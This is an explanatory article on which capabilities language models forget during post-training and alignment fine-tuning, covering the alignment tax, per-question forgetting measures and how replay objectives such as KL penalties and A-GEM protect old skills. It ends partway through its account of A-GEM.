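# Which capabilities survive alignment fine-tuning, and how the choice of replayed data affects it

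## What are post-training, forgetting and replay?

Large language models are neural networks that learn to predict text, and their developers train them in stages. Pretraining, the first and by far the longest stage, supplies most of a model's knowledge of language, facts and code. All later training is called post-training. It includes alignment fine-tuning, which aims to make a model helpful, honest and unwilling to assist harm. Because every stage changes the same network, later stages can weaken what it learned earlier. Researchers call this forgetting. The oldest remedy is replay, or rehearsal, which means training on old data again while the network learns something new. Developers can seldom replay everything, so some rule, deliberate or accidental, determines which data is replayed and how often. Researchers don't yet know how much that rule also determines which abilities a model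 keeps.

### From web text to a conversational model

The Allen Institute for AI published the data and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 family of models along with the finished models, which makes them convenient to follow through training. *Represented but misread* (2026), which compares models before and after post-training, included Olmo models for that reason. The version described here is Olmo 3 Instruct 7B, a conversational model with 7 billion weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network.

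In pretraining, the network reads running text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or fragment of a word) that might come next. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that did come next. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pretraining mix of 5.93 trillion tokens: 76.1% from web pages, 13.6% from academic PDFs, 6.9% from computer code, and the remainder from mathematics and encyclopaedia articles. The team sorted web pages by topic and quality, dropped poor ones and repeated the best up to seven times, so data selection began long before post-training. Two shorter stages followed, one of 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, and one of 50 billion to accustom the model to long documents. The first of these already contained some instructions and worked reasoning,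 so pretraining and post-training are not sharply separated.

Post-training starts with supervised fine-tuning. The model still learns to predict the next token, but *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains that the text now consists of prompts paired with responses, which teach it to follow instructions. Olmo 3 Instruct goes through two rounds of this, first on answers that begin with long reasoning traces and then on direct answers. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), the developers kept the reasoning round because it improved the model's mathematics and code without making its replies longer.

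The next stage is preference optimisation, done here with direct preference optimisation (DPO). Each training item holds a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one, and training adjusts the weights to favour the preferred response over the rejected one. Many of the Olmo 3 pairs combine a large model's answer with a much smaller model's answer to the same prompt. The contrast between the two answers matters more than the quality of the better one. When Ettinger and colleagues trained a development version of the reasoning model to imitate only the preferred answers, its average test score fell from 70.3 to 64.5, whereas training on the pairs instead raised it to 72.9.

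In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each prompt and a checker scores them. The checker compares a mathematical result with a reference solution, runs a program on test cases, or uses a small function to test whether the answer met the constraints in the prompt. Answers in open-ended chat can't be checked this way, so another language model grades them between 0 and 1. The training signal for answer *i* in a group of *G* is its reward minus the group's average, *A*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − mean(*r*₁, …, *r*_G). Training makes answers with above-average rewards more probable and the others less probable. This stage is close to on-policy training, which means training on the model's own current output, whereas the supervised and preference stages rely mostly on text from other sources.

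In the post-training data reported by Ettinger and colleagues, safety prompts are those in the three datasets that they classify as safety data.

| Stage | What the model trains on | Prompts | Safety prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, reasoning | Answers with reasoning traces | 2,268,468 | 89,642 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, conversation | Direct answers | 2,152,112 | 110,295 |
| Preference optimisation | Preferred and rejected answers | 259,922 | 26,671 |
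| Reinforcement learning | The model's own answers, scored | 171,950 | No safety category |

### One set of weights

In a language model, skills such as arithmetic, Spanish and politeness share weights. An update computed from examples of one skill changes those weights without regard to the effect on the others.

A network with two weights can show why forgetting happens. Suppose its output is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, and that with both weights at 1 it correctly answers 2 to the input (1, 1). We then train it to answer 3 to the input (1, 0). Only *w*₁ affects the new answer, so training raises *w*₁ to 3 and leaves *w*₂ at 1. The network now answers the new input correctly, but its answer to (1, 1) has changed from 2 to 4. Weights of 3 and −1 would get both answers right, but training on the new example alone can't reach them because it never changes *w*₂. Training on both examples together does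 reach them.

Real networks have the same problem in many more dimensions. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), a review of the first decade of research on the subject, describes learning as movement through a space of possible weights. Training on new patterns moves the network to a new point, which may be useless for the old patterns, and in some parts of the space even a small change ruins earlier learning. Designers cannot simply stop patterns from sharing weights, because that sharing also allows a network to generalise and to cope with incomplete input.

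In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen ran the experiment that made the problem famous. They taught a small network the 17 addition facts involving one (1 + 1 up to 9 + 1, and 1 + 2 up to 1 + 9) until it got them all right. They then taught it the 17 facts involving two, without going back to the ones. French reports that accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within the first five learning trials, to 1% after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth. McCloskey and Cohen called this catastrophic interference, but it is now more often called catastrophic forgetting.

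People forget more gradually than neural networks do. In a human experiment that McCloskey and Cohen took as their model, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables, and their memory of the old pairs faded gradually. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) states that the brain can add skills without compromising old ones, an ability that deep networks almost completely lack. One long-standing proposal is that the brain can do this because it divides the work of memory between two systems, the hippocampus and the neocortex.

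The addition network's collapse is a poor guide to how language models will behave, because that network was tiny and had learned nothing else. French also describes work by McRae and Hetherington in which catastrophic interference disappeared when a network was first trained on random samples from a highly structured domain, presumably because new examples then resembled what it had already learned. Modern language models have had this kind of pretraining on an enormous scale.

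Skills in language models still interfere with each other. While choosing data for supervised fine-tuning, Ettinger and colleagues ran trials on an earlier model, OLMo 2. Adding instruction-following examples to a base mixture raised the score on an instruction test from 61.7 to 74.1 but lowered a coding score from 23.2 to 14.6. Adding safety examples instead lowered the coding score to 14.0. Each trial used a mixture rather than training on one skill after another, so these are cases of interference, not forgetting.

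Forgetting is a measured loss, after further training, of something the model did correctly before, and this loss can be shallow. Early experiments counted a pattern as forgotten if the network's output strayed too far from the original answer. Hetherington and Seidenberg measured relearning time instead, and found that networks that completely failed the original test could often recover the old associations very quickly. Later work also found deeper losses.

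### Rehearsal and pseudorehearsal

In 1995 Anthony Robins described two remedies for forgetting, rehearsal and pseudorehearsal. Rehearsal mixes some old training items with the new ones, so that each update has to fit both. The stored set of old items is now called a replay buffer. Pseudorehearsal is for cases where the old items were not kept. Before the new training starts, one feeds random inputs through the network, records the outputs, and treats these input–output pairs as if they were old items. The pairs need not resemble the original data. They work by training the network to keep responding as it did before.

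Language models can be used for something similar, since they can produce text that looks like their own training data. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) taught a very small model four tasks on three-digit numbers, one after another: addition, reversing the digits, sorting them, and addition modulo 1000. Under ordinary training, each new task destroyed the model's accuracy on the earlier ones. When the team froze a copy of the model before each new task and sampled practice examples from it, the forgetting disappeared.

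Self-generated replay was also effective for a working assistant, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which the team trained to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. To collect replay text, they gave the model only the marker that opens a document and let it continue. It produced the title of a clinical trial, a history of the Cinderella story, and the opening lines of a Python program. Training penalized the model for changing its predictions on such text, and it learned Verilog while losing almost nothing on three tests of science and general knowledge.

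### What a model can do, and what it does

A test score can drop because an ability has gone, or because the model has changed its habits. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, a set of tests for tracking forgetting, keep three things apart:

- What a model can do when prompted well, its capability: solving a school arithmetic problem, for instance.
- What it does by default: whether it complies with an unsafe request or refuses it.
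- How reliably it carries out instructions: whether, told to answer in a fixed data format, it returns something that a program can parse.

The three can change independently. Thede and colleagues trained a large Qwen model further on legal data and found that its scores for factual knowledge and instruction-following barely changed, rising 0.4% and 0.7%. But its robustness across languages, a capability, fell by 16.4%, and its verbosity measure, which reflects a default, fell by 4.3%. A developer who ran only the standard tests of factual knowledge and instruction-following would have missed both declines.

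Their own definition of forgetting covers any systematic drift that harms capabilities, behaviour or reliability. Marek and colleagues define it more broadly, as any change in a model's outputs on earlier data. Under that definition, a model that has learned to refuse bomb-making questions has forgotten something, even though the training was meant to teach it to refuse. For safety, it is more useful to ask which capability or default changed, and whether anyone intended the change.

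A change in a model's default behavior is easy to mistake for a lost capability, as Olmo 3 Instruct shows. Its first round of supervised fine-tuning trained it to write out long reasoning. After the second round, it gave short answers without reasoning traces, but the benefit of the first round remained. An intermediate version trained in both rounds averaged 47.8 on a set of tests, against 44.5 for one that had skipped the reasoning round. *Represented but misread* makes the related argument that post-training changes how models read out what they represent internally. If so, a wrong answer after post-training is weak evidence that the model has lost the underlying knowledge.

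### Two claims about replay

The weaker of two claims about why replay matters is that it affects how much a model keeps. The results of Marek and colleagues support this directly, but a model that has used up its capacity has to lose something no matter what data is replayed. For example, a 6-million-weight model pretrained on 100 billion tokens could not improve its Spanish without losing English.

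The strong form of the claim is that the choice of replayed text decides which capabilities a model keeps. Testing this requires keeping the amount of replay fixed, varying the content, and checking whether the surviving capabilities change with it; comparing replay with no replay is not enough. The claim would be false if replaying almost any broad sample of text protected all capabilities equally, or if most capabilities survived without replay because the new training never disturbed them. The Verilog experiment used broad replay text and tested general knowledge, so it doesn't show what would happen to an ability absent from the replay text, or to the model's refusals.

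Alignment training can erode what a model learned in pretraining, and later training can erode the aligned behaviour. Results from Olmo 3 Instruct 7B hint at both. During its reinforcement-learning stage, its score on a test of factual recall fell from 20.7 to 14.1 and its safety score fell from 89.9 to 87.6. In the 32-billion-weight version, however, the safety score rose slightly, from 88.9 to 89.5.

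To protect pretrained skills through replay, a developer has to sample from trillions of tokens, and anything left out of the sample isn't replayed. The data for protecting refusals is far smaller. For example, the conversational round of Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning included about 110,000 safety prompts. But the people who train a finished model further, such as a law firm or a hospital, often didn't build it, and for most models they have neither the pretraining text nor the safety prompts to replay.

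## Which capabilities do language models lose in post-training?

After post-training, a language model usually gets some questions wrong that it used to get right, and gets others right that it used to get wrong. Across about 30 published models, the share of test questions that went from right to wrong ranged from about 1% to 29%, and losses were much larger in some subjects than in others. The usual knowledge tests do not detect other losses, such as weaker performance in languages other than English.

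### The alignment tax

InstructGPT is a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. Contractors wrote example answers for supervised fine-tuning and ranked the model's outputs. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which answer people will prefer. It then used reinforcement learning to train GPT-3 to give answers that the reward model scored highly. People much preferred the results, but scores on several standard tests fell. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, called this loss an "alignment tax". They wanted to keep it low because a high tax gives people a reason to keep using unaligned models.

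The scores below are for the largest model, which had 175 billion weights. Each prompt included a few solved examples.

| Test | GPT-3 | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD v2) | 69.75 | 65.90 | 51.95 |
| Reading with counting and arithmetic (DROP) | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.93 | 35.07 | 26.58 |
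| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 |
| Judging whether a conclusion follows (RTE) | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 |

Reading comprehension scores fell by almost 18 points and translation scores by more than 13, while the score on the inference test rose. OpenAI avoided most of the losses in its preferred version of InstructGPT by mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement learning. Larger size did not protect against the losses, since on SQuAD v2 the version with 1.3 billion parameters lost about 11 points, fewer than the largest version.

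The two reading tests score an answer by its overlap with a short reference answer, so a model that has learned to reply in full sentences can lose points without misreading anything. The form of the prompt also affects the scores. Supervised fine-tuning appeared to cut the DROP score from 27.53 to 15.79 when the prompt had no solved examples, but the score did not fall when examples were included, as the table shows. The loss after reinforcement learning was more robust, since it appeared with both kinds of prompt.

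In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) tracked the tax during training. They fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion weights, on conversations. Then they repeatedly had it write several answers to each prompt and trained it on the one a reward model scored highest. As the reward rose, performance on translation and reading comprehension kept falling. Performance on common-sense question answering improved at first and then fell too, so a developer who tested only common sense early in the run would have seen no tax.

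Lin and colleagues measured the alignment tax against the instruction-tuned model, whereas Ouyang and colleagues measured it against the original GPT-3. Lin and colleagues' figures therefore leave out any capabilities already lost in instruction tuning. They also show that a model can forget even during on-policy training, when it trains only on answers it wrote itself.

### Counting answers one by one

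An average score can hide forgetting. If a model loses 100 correct answers and gains 100 others, its average stays the same, although knowing one fact does not make up for losing another. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore compared a model's answers to the same questions before and after training. For a test of *N* questions, they defined two quantities:

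- Forgetting: *F* = (questions right before and wrong after) / *N*
- Backward transfer: *BT* = (questions wrong before and right after) / *N*

The term "backward transfer" comes from research on continual learning, where it describes the effect of later training on earlier tasks.

Most knowledge tests are multiple-choice, which creates a complication. A model may guess correctly before training and incorrectly afterwards without having forgotten anything. To correct for this, Harmon and colleagues assumed that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among *k* options. Guessing then produces *k* − 1 wrong answers for every lucky one. If *p* is the share of right answers before training, the share of lucky answers is (1 − *p*)/(*k* − 1). Multiplying this by the share of wrong answers after training, 1 − *q*, gives the forgetting expected from chance:

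*F*_chance = (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) / (*k* − 1)

*F*_true = max(*F* − *F*_chance, 0)

The correction subtracts the same amount from backward transfer, so it does not affect the net change unless one of the two results would fall below zero.

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions with four options each, and a model answers 800 correctly before training and 700 after. Comparing the answers one by one shows that 150 went from right to wrong and 50 from wrong to right. Raw forgetting is 15% and raw backward transfer is 5%. The chance term is 0.2 × 0.3 / 3, or 2%, which leaves 13% for forgetting and 3% for backward transfer. The average score would have shown only a 10-point drop. (Harmon and colleagues give a shorter example in which accuracy also falls from 80% to 70% but raw forgetting is 10%. They put the corrected figure at about 6%, but their formula gives 8%.)

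The same reasoning limits how much a model can forget. About 67 of the 800 right answers in the example were lucky guesses, which leaves about 733 that the model could forget. Forgetting 130 of those is a loss of 18%.

This correction is probably too small. It treats lucky guesses as no more likely than other correct answers to become wrong after training, but a model often has to guess again on the questions it guessed before. If training changed nothing, and the model knew the same 733 answers and guessed the other 267 both times, about 50 questions would still go from right to wrong (267 × ¼ × ¾), and the formula would subtract only 13 of them. Real models don't guess evenly and may repeat the same wrong answer, so the shortfall is likely to be smaller in practice. One model in the study, INTELLECT-2, seems to have barely changed during its training, and its corrected forgetting was 1.3%.

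### Losses by stage and subject

Harmon and colleagues applied their method to about 30 models, mostly from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, using 12 public benchmarks. They compared each model with the version it was trained from. In the table, a base model has had only pretraining, and an instruct model is a developer's finished assistant. The row for instruction tuning therefore covers everything the developer did to turn the base model into the instruct model.

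| Training | Models | Forgetting | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on code or mathematics | 5 | 6.4–12.9% | 4.2–6.3% |
| Instruction tuning | 9 | 6.7–13.0% | 7.4–11.4% |
| Reasoning training of a base model | 5 | 5.4–21.4% | 6.7–15.4% |
| Reasoning training of an instruct model, little data | 5 | 2.6–7.7% | 5.8–9.1% |
| Reasoning training of an instruct model, much data | 7 | 1.3–28.8% | 1.4–9.7% |

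An average score can hide many of the changes instruction tuning makes. After tuning, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model got 8.0% of questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and 8.9% right that it had previously answered incorrectly. Its average would have risen by about one point, although roughly one answer in six had changed.

Gains and losses were concentrated in different subjects. Across the nine instruction-tuned models, backward transfer in mathematics ranged from 14% to 22%, while forgetting stayed below 9%. In Harmon and colleagues' culture category, forgetting ranged from 12% to 25%, and backward transfer was at most 8%. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest loss in culture, about a third of its prior knowledge of the subject. Forgetting was also high in the knowledge category, at 7% to 23%.

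The category names are broader than the tests they cover. "Culture" consists of two tasks, one about sports and one about recommending films. "Knowledge" includes general facts, but also counting objects and answering questions about short stories. Forgetting was lower, at 5% to 14%, in the much broader liberal arts category, which includes history, law and philosophy. Harmon and colleagues grouped tests partly because they showed similar trends, which makes losses look more concentrated by subject than they would under categories chosen in advance. The results show that losses are uneven, but they are weaker evidence that post-training erodes cultural knowledge in general.

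Harmon and colleagues attribute much of the backward transfer in mathematics to better access to existing knowledge. Base models often need carefully written prompts to produce answers that draw on this knowledge, and instruction tuning makes them easier to prompt.

Training base models to reason produced even larger gains in mathematics, of up to 35%, and caused about as much forgetting as instruction tuning. The exception was Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, which forgot 21.4% overall. Its answers followed the prompt poorly and sometimes contained random text in several languages.

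Results varied most when developers gave an instruct model a large amount of reasoning training. OpenThinker2, with 32 billion weights, forgot 2.9%, while two models trained on code reasoning forgot 15% and 18%, and a model trained on mathematics forgot 29%. Training on a mixture of subjects seemed to preserve more than training on code alone, which is consistent with the content of the training data affecting what survives. But these models also differed in size and starting point, and Harmon and colleagues found no single factor that explained the pattern. Some of the measured loss came from how the models formatted their answers. For example, when the answer options were numbers, the code models sometimes gave the number instead of the letter beside it, so a test that expected a letter could mark a correct answer wrong.

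Larger models generally forgot less. Among the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of programming models, forgetting fell from 13.0% at 3 billion weights to 8.4% at 32 billion. In the InstructGPT results, by contrast, the largest model lost the most on reading comprehension.

Harmon and colleagues conclude that ordinary post-training causes far less forgetting than the continual-learning literature suggests. Most of the earlier language-model experiments they list reported high forgetting. In one, scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by about 10%. Such experiments often fine-tune a model on one task after another, whereas developers usually mix many kinds of data within a training stage. Developers also tend to drop training runs that visibly damage a model, so released models are a favourable sample. Fine-tuning a finished model on a narrow dataset probably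 causes more forgetting than Harmon and colleagues found.

### Losses that knowledge tests miss

Thede and colleagues used CapTrack to study further training of finished models. They label its three groups of tests "can" (capabilities), "will" (defaults) and "how" (reliability):

- "Can" covers knowledge and reasoning, and also whether a model still succeeds when a question is reworded or in another language.
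- "Will" covers refusals, completeness, length and formatting.
- "How" covers following instructions, using software tools, citing sources and keeping to commitments made earlier in a conversation.

The tests draw on 28 existing benchmarks. Every result is a relative change from the model's original score, so a fall from 50 to 45 counts as −10%.

Thede and colleagues took seven instruct models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with between 4 billion and 80 billion weights, and trained them further on law or medicine. They used one pass over 60,000 instruction examples, one pass over 126,000 preference pairs, or both in sequence. About half of the instruction examples were general ones included as replay, which reduced some capability losses and increased others.

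Instruction tuning did far more damage than preference optimisation, with an average change of −12.7%, compared with about −2.5% for DPO, the form of preference optimisation also used for Olmo 3. In the main runs, the instruction-tuned models trained on different data and with a learning rate five times as high, which could have explained the gap. Thede and colleagues repeated the comparison using the same amount of data, mix of subjects, learning rate and batch size for both methods, and the average change with DPO was still only about −2.5%. They suspect that DPO does less damage because its training objective compares the model with a frozen copy of the original.

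On LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, the seven models improved by an average of 4.3% with DPO and 2.3% with instruction tuning, so the legal results give no sign that models forget less with DPO simply because they learn less. The medical results were mixed, with instruction tuning ahead on some tests and DPO on others.

Within the "can" group, the worst losses were in languages other than English. Instruction tuning on legal data lowered the Llama models' multilingual scores by as much as 29%, and even DPO lowered them by around 9%. The Gemma models were largely unaffected. In the largest of the seven models, a Qwen model with 80 billion weights, multilingual robustness fell by 16.4% while the knowledge score (on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU) rose by 0.4%. Instruction tuning also reduced knowledge and skills, by 4.3% for Llama and 11.3% for Gemma, mostly because of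 losses in mathematics and code. All three families largely kept their ability to answer questions from a supplied text.

Default behaviour changed even more. After instruction tuning, measures of length fell by 36% for Llama and 39% for Gemma, but by only 3% for Qwen. In another test, Thede and colleagues removed the question from a long prompt by cutting off the end. Gemma became much more likely to refuse such prompts, and its score fell by 55%. DPO made some models less likely to refuse unsafe requests, with a fall of 1% for Qwen and 7% for Llama.

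In the "how" group, instruction tuning lowered Llama's score for following instructions by 13.5%, but running DPO afterwards reduced the loss to 1.7%. Llama's ability to keep to instructions across several turns of a conversation fell by 16.6%, and DPO recovered only part of that loss.

Several of these changes may be welcome. A law firm might prefer shorter answers, and refusing a prompt that contains no question is a minor fault at most. Thede and colleagues acknowledge that their scores measure drift, and that whether the drift is desirable depends on how the model is used. The overall figure of −12.7% therefore includes changes of style as well as lost abilities, so it isn't the share of a model's abilities that disappeared.

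### Why the two studies disagree

Mathematics improved in the study by Harmon and colleagues and declined in CapTrack, largely because the two studies started with models at different stages of training. Most of the gains in the first study came from base models, which had not yet learned to work through a problem on request. The models in CapTrack had already been trained to do this, so further training on legal or medical text could add little to their mathematical ability and could disrupt what they had learned.

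The headline numbers also measure different things. Harmon and colleagues found 13.0% forgetting in their smallest instruction-tuned code model, meaning that 13 in every 100 test questions went from right to wrong, before counting any gains. Thede and colleagues found an average change of −12.7%. This figure averages relative changes in many scores, so gains offset losses both across abilities and within each score. Low starting scores also have more influence on the average. A two-point drop is −20% for a model that began at 10 and −2.5% for one that began at 80, which makes stronger models look more stable.

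This may partly explain why the studies disagree about model size. CapTrack found no consistent advantage for larger models, except in citing sources. It also mixed three model families whose developers had trained them in different and partly undisclosed ways, while Harmon and colleagues could compare several sizes within one family.

The losses a study finds also depend on its tests. The benchmarks that Harmon and colleagues used are almost entirely in English and mostly multiple-choice, so they could not have revealed a large multilingual loss. CapTrack covers more behaviour but cannot show which individual facts a model lost. A study combining the two methods would count individual answers across many languages and kinds of task.

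### Forgetting during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning had mixed effects in the two studies. Thede and colleagues found an average loss of about 4% after using it on three mid-sized models, and it barely changed INTELLECT-2. But Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, which had also gone through reinforcement learning, showed 21.4% forgetting, and Harmon and colleagues found that reasoning training caused similar forgetting whether it used reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning. Both studies compared models only before and after training, which can miss abilities that a model gained and then lost during training.

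*Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (November 2026) finds such losses even in training on a single, fixed dataset. This is surprising because the algorithm keeps drawing prompts at random from the same collection. The cause is the training signal, which, as with Olmo 3, compares each answer's reward with its group's average. If the model writes eight answers to a problem and all are correct, or all are wrong, every reward equals the average and the signal is zero, so only problems that the model solves some of the time change its weights.

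As the model improves, the set of problems that affect its weights changes, even though the dataset stays the same. A problem the model has mastered still comes up but no longer provides a training signal, while updates from other problems can overwrite the solution. If the model starts to fail on the problem again, the signal returns, which helps explain why performance can swing back and forth during long runs. The study also used supervised fine-tuning to isolate the effect of this changing selection, and found that replay could reduce both the forgetting and the swings.

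Reinforcement learning can also cause a loss that ordinary accuracy doesn't measure. Pass@*k* counts the problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Earlier work cited in the study found that the range of problems a model can solve given many attempts can shrink during reinforcement learning. With enough attempts, the base model may then solve as many problems as the trained model or more, even if the trained model is more likely to succeed on its first try.

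## How does replay keep an old capability in place?

Replay protects an old capability by shifting each weight update towards a direction that suits the old examples as well as the new ones. Other capabilities benefit only if they depend on the weights in a similar way, so one can stay intact while another declines.

### A single training step

Training lowers a number called the loss, which is high when the model predicts its training text badly. Each skill has its own loss, measured on text that calls for that skill. The gradient of a loss is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives how steeply the loss would rise if that weight increased. To improve on the new task, the training algorithm moves the weights *θ* a short distance against the new task's gradient:

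*θ* ← *θ* − *η* *g*_new

The learning rate *η* sets the size of the step. If the step is small, the loss on an old skill changes by roughly that skill's own gradient times the movement of the weights:

Δ*L*_old ≈ −*η* (*g*_old · *g*_new)

The dot product multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds the products. When it is positive, a step on the new task also lowers the old loss, and when it is negative, the step raises the old loss. Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*, call the first case transfer and the second interference.

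In *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested this account on language models with 1 billion to 7 billion weights. They gave each model an exam, trained it on the questions it got wrong, and checked which of its earlier right answers it lost. Among the right answers whose gradients had a negative dot product with the gradient of the new training, they compared the most negative third with the third closest to zero. On MMLU, the largest model forgot 36.0% of the most negative group and 0.9% of the other. Most combinations of model and exam showed a similar contrast, but for one Llama model on medical questions the figures were close, at 12.6% and 11.1%.

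The formula ignores the curvature of the loss. The loss on a thoroughly learned skill is near its minimum, where the gradient is close to zero, so the formula predicts almost no harm from any one step. But over thousands of steps, the weights can drift far enough to damage the skill. *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026), a study of simulated electrical circuits that learn, found that forgetting grew as the second task changed from identical to the first to its opposite, but it treats gradient overlap as a local diagnostic, not a complete theory of forgetting.

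### A worked example

Suppose a model has two weights. The gradient is (−0.6, 0.8) for the new task, (1, 0) for an old skill that we rehearse, and (0, −1) for an old skill that we don't.

Without replay, the step follows only the new task's gradient. The dot product of that gradient with itself is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, so the new task's loss falls by 1.0*η*. Its dot product with the rehearsed skill's gradient is −0.6, so that skill's loss rises by 0.6*η*. The other skill's loss rises by 0.8*η*.

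Equal-weight replay adds the rehearsed skill's gradient to the new one, giving (0.4, 0.8). The last column shows the same calculation with this combined gradient.

| Loss | Gradient | Change without replay | Change with replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| New task | (−0.6, 0.8) | −1.0*η* | −0.4*η* |
| Rehearsed skill | (1, 0) | +0.6*η* | −0.4*η* |
| Unrehearsed skill | (0, −1) | +0.8*η* | +0.8*η* |

The rehearsed skill now improves, and the unrehearsed skill deteriorates exactly as fast as before. New learning slows to less than half its former speed. (If the old examples displaced half of the new ones instead of being extra, every figure in the last column would halve.)

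The slowdown can in principle increase the damage to skills that replay leaves out. If the gradients stayed the same, training with replay would need two and a half steps to learn as much as ordinary training does in one. By then the unrehearsed skill's loss would have risen by 2.0*η* instead of 0.8*η*. Real gradients change during training, so these numbers don't predict what a language model will do.

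In experiments on image classifiers, *Forget Forgetting* (2025) found that a large replay buffer reduced forgetting but slowed learning by weakening the signal from new tasks.

### When rehearsing one skill protects another

Replay did nothing for the unrehearsed skill in the example because its gradient was at right angles to the rehearsed one. In general, if replay has weight *λ*, the loss on an unrehearsed skill *u* changes by

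Δ*L*ᵤ ≈ −*η* (*g*ᵤ · *g*_new + *λ* *g*ᵤ · *g*_replay)

The second term is the protection that the skill gets from replay of another skill. Suppose the first skill's gradient were (0.6, −0.8), directly opposed to the new task's. Its loss would rise by 1.0*η* without replay but only by 0.4*η* with it, because its gradient points partly in the same direction as the rehearsed skill's. If the second term were negative, replay would do further harm.

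Two skills can share gradients in this way only if they use some of the same weights and both improve when those weights change in the same direction.

Training on one skill can greatly improve a closely related one. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training four models to judge the sentiment of Yelp reviews also improved their performance on SST-2, a sentiment test built from film reviews, by 23.5% to 94.5%. Some of this gain may come from learning to answer with a sentiment label. The overlap between the components important for each task was a poor guide to the size of the gain, since the model that improved most had the smallest overlap, at 17%.

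The same study also included pairs of tasks that interfered with each other. In every pair, freezing the components that both tasks used and training only the rest improved performance on the old task, by 2% to 84%. So shared components, which helped when the tasks were alike, did harm when they conflicted.

Unrelated skills may barely affect each other in large models. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) inserted examples of a rare task into ordinary training text and measured how closely the gradient from the surrounding text aligned with the rare task's gradient. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, the average was 0.10 for a model with 20 million weights, though it varied widely between batches, and less than 0.0001 for a model with 1 billion weights. When the gradients are nearly at right angles, training on ordinary text does little to disturb the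 rare skill, but by the first-order formula, replaying ordinary text would also do little to protect it. The measurement covered one artificial task and a selected set of neurons, so it is only suggestive about skills such as translation or chemistry.

Training can also encourage the gradients of different examples to point in similar directions. Riemer and colleagues add a term to the loss that rewards positive dot products between the gradients of pairs of examples. Calculating this term directly takes a lot of compute, so they approximate it by periodically moving the weights part of the way back to their values several steps earlier. In *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026), Abbes, Subbaraj and colleagues combined this method with replay while training models on one language after another. Every 500 steps, they kept only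 a tenth of the change in the weights since the last adjustment. Both replay and gradient alignment made learning more stable. A skill outside the replay buffer benefits from gradient alignment only if the alignment carries over to examples the model didn't see.

### What each replay objective holds fixed

Most replay methods add a second term to the loss:

*L*_total = *L*_new + *λ* *L*_replay

They differ in what they measure on the old material. The simplest choice is the ordinary next-token loss. For a token *y* that follows a context *c* in the replayed text, it is

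*L*_NTP = −log *p*(*y* | *c*)

where *p* is the probability given by the model in training. This loss ties the model to the text, and the earlier model's predictions play no part. It works as replay when the text resembles what the model originally learned from.

A KL penalty compares the model in training with a frozen copy from before the new training began. If *p*₀ stands for the copy's probabilities, the penalty at each position is a sum over every token *v* in the vocabulary:

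*L*_KL = Σᵥ *p*₀(*v* | *c*) log [*p*₀(*v* | *c*) / *p*(*v* | *c*)]

The penalty is zero if the two models make identical predictions and positive otherwise. It preserves the old model's full set of predictions on the replayed text, including its mistakes.

Suppose the frozen model assigns a probability of 0.6 to "large", 0.3 to "big" and 0.1 to all other words, and the next word in the replayed text is "big". The next-token loss immediately raises the probability of "big" and lowers the rest. The KL penalty has no effect until the new training has shifted the probabilities, and then it pushes them back towards 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

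Logit distillation works on the raw scores that a network computes before converting them into probabilities. Dark Experience Replay, a method that Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, designed for image classifiers, stores each selected image *x* along with the scores *z*₀ that the network gave it at the time. Later training penalises the squared distance between the stored scores and the current ones, *z*(*x*):

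*L*_DER = ‖*z*₀ − *z*(*x*)‖²

Matching the stored scores by squared distance constrains the model slightly more than the KL penalty does, because adding the same amount to every score changes the squared distance but not the probabilities that the KL penalty compares. The stored scores come from many points during training, and after a sudden change in the data they may be heavily biased towards earlier tasks. A variant called DER++ therefore also trains on the correct labels of the stored images. Storage is harder for language models. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, each position in the text needs 32,000 stored scores, unless the developer keeps a frozen copy of the old model and recomputes them.

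A-GEM, introduced by Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, uses old examples to correct the step instead of adding a term to the loss. At each step it computes a reference gradient, *g*_ref, from a random batch of stored examples. If the new gradient *g* has a negative dot product with the reference, the method removes the conflicting part:

*g*′ = *g* − [(*g* · *g*_ref) / (*g*_ref · *g*_ref)] *g*_ref

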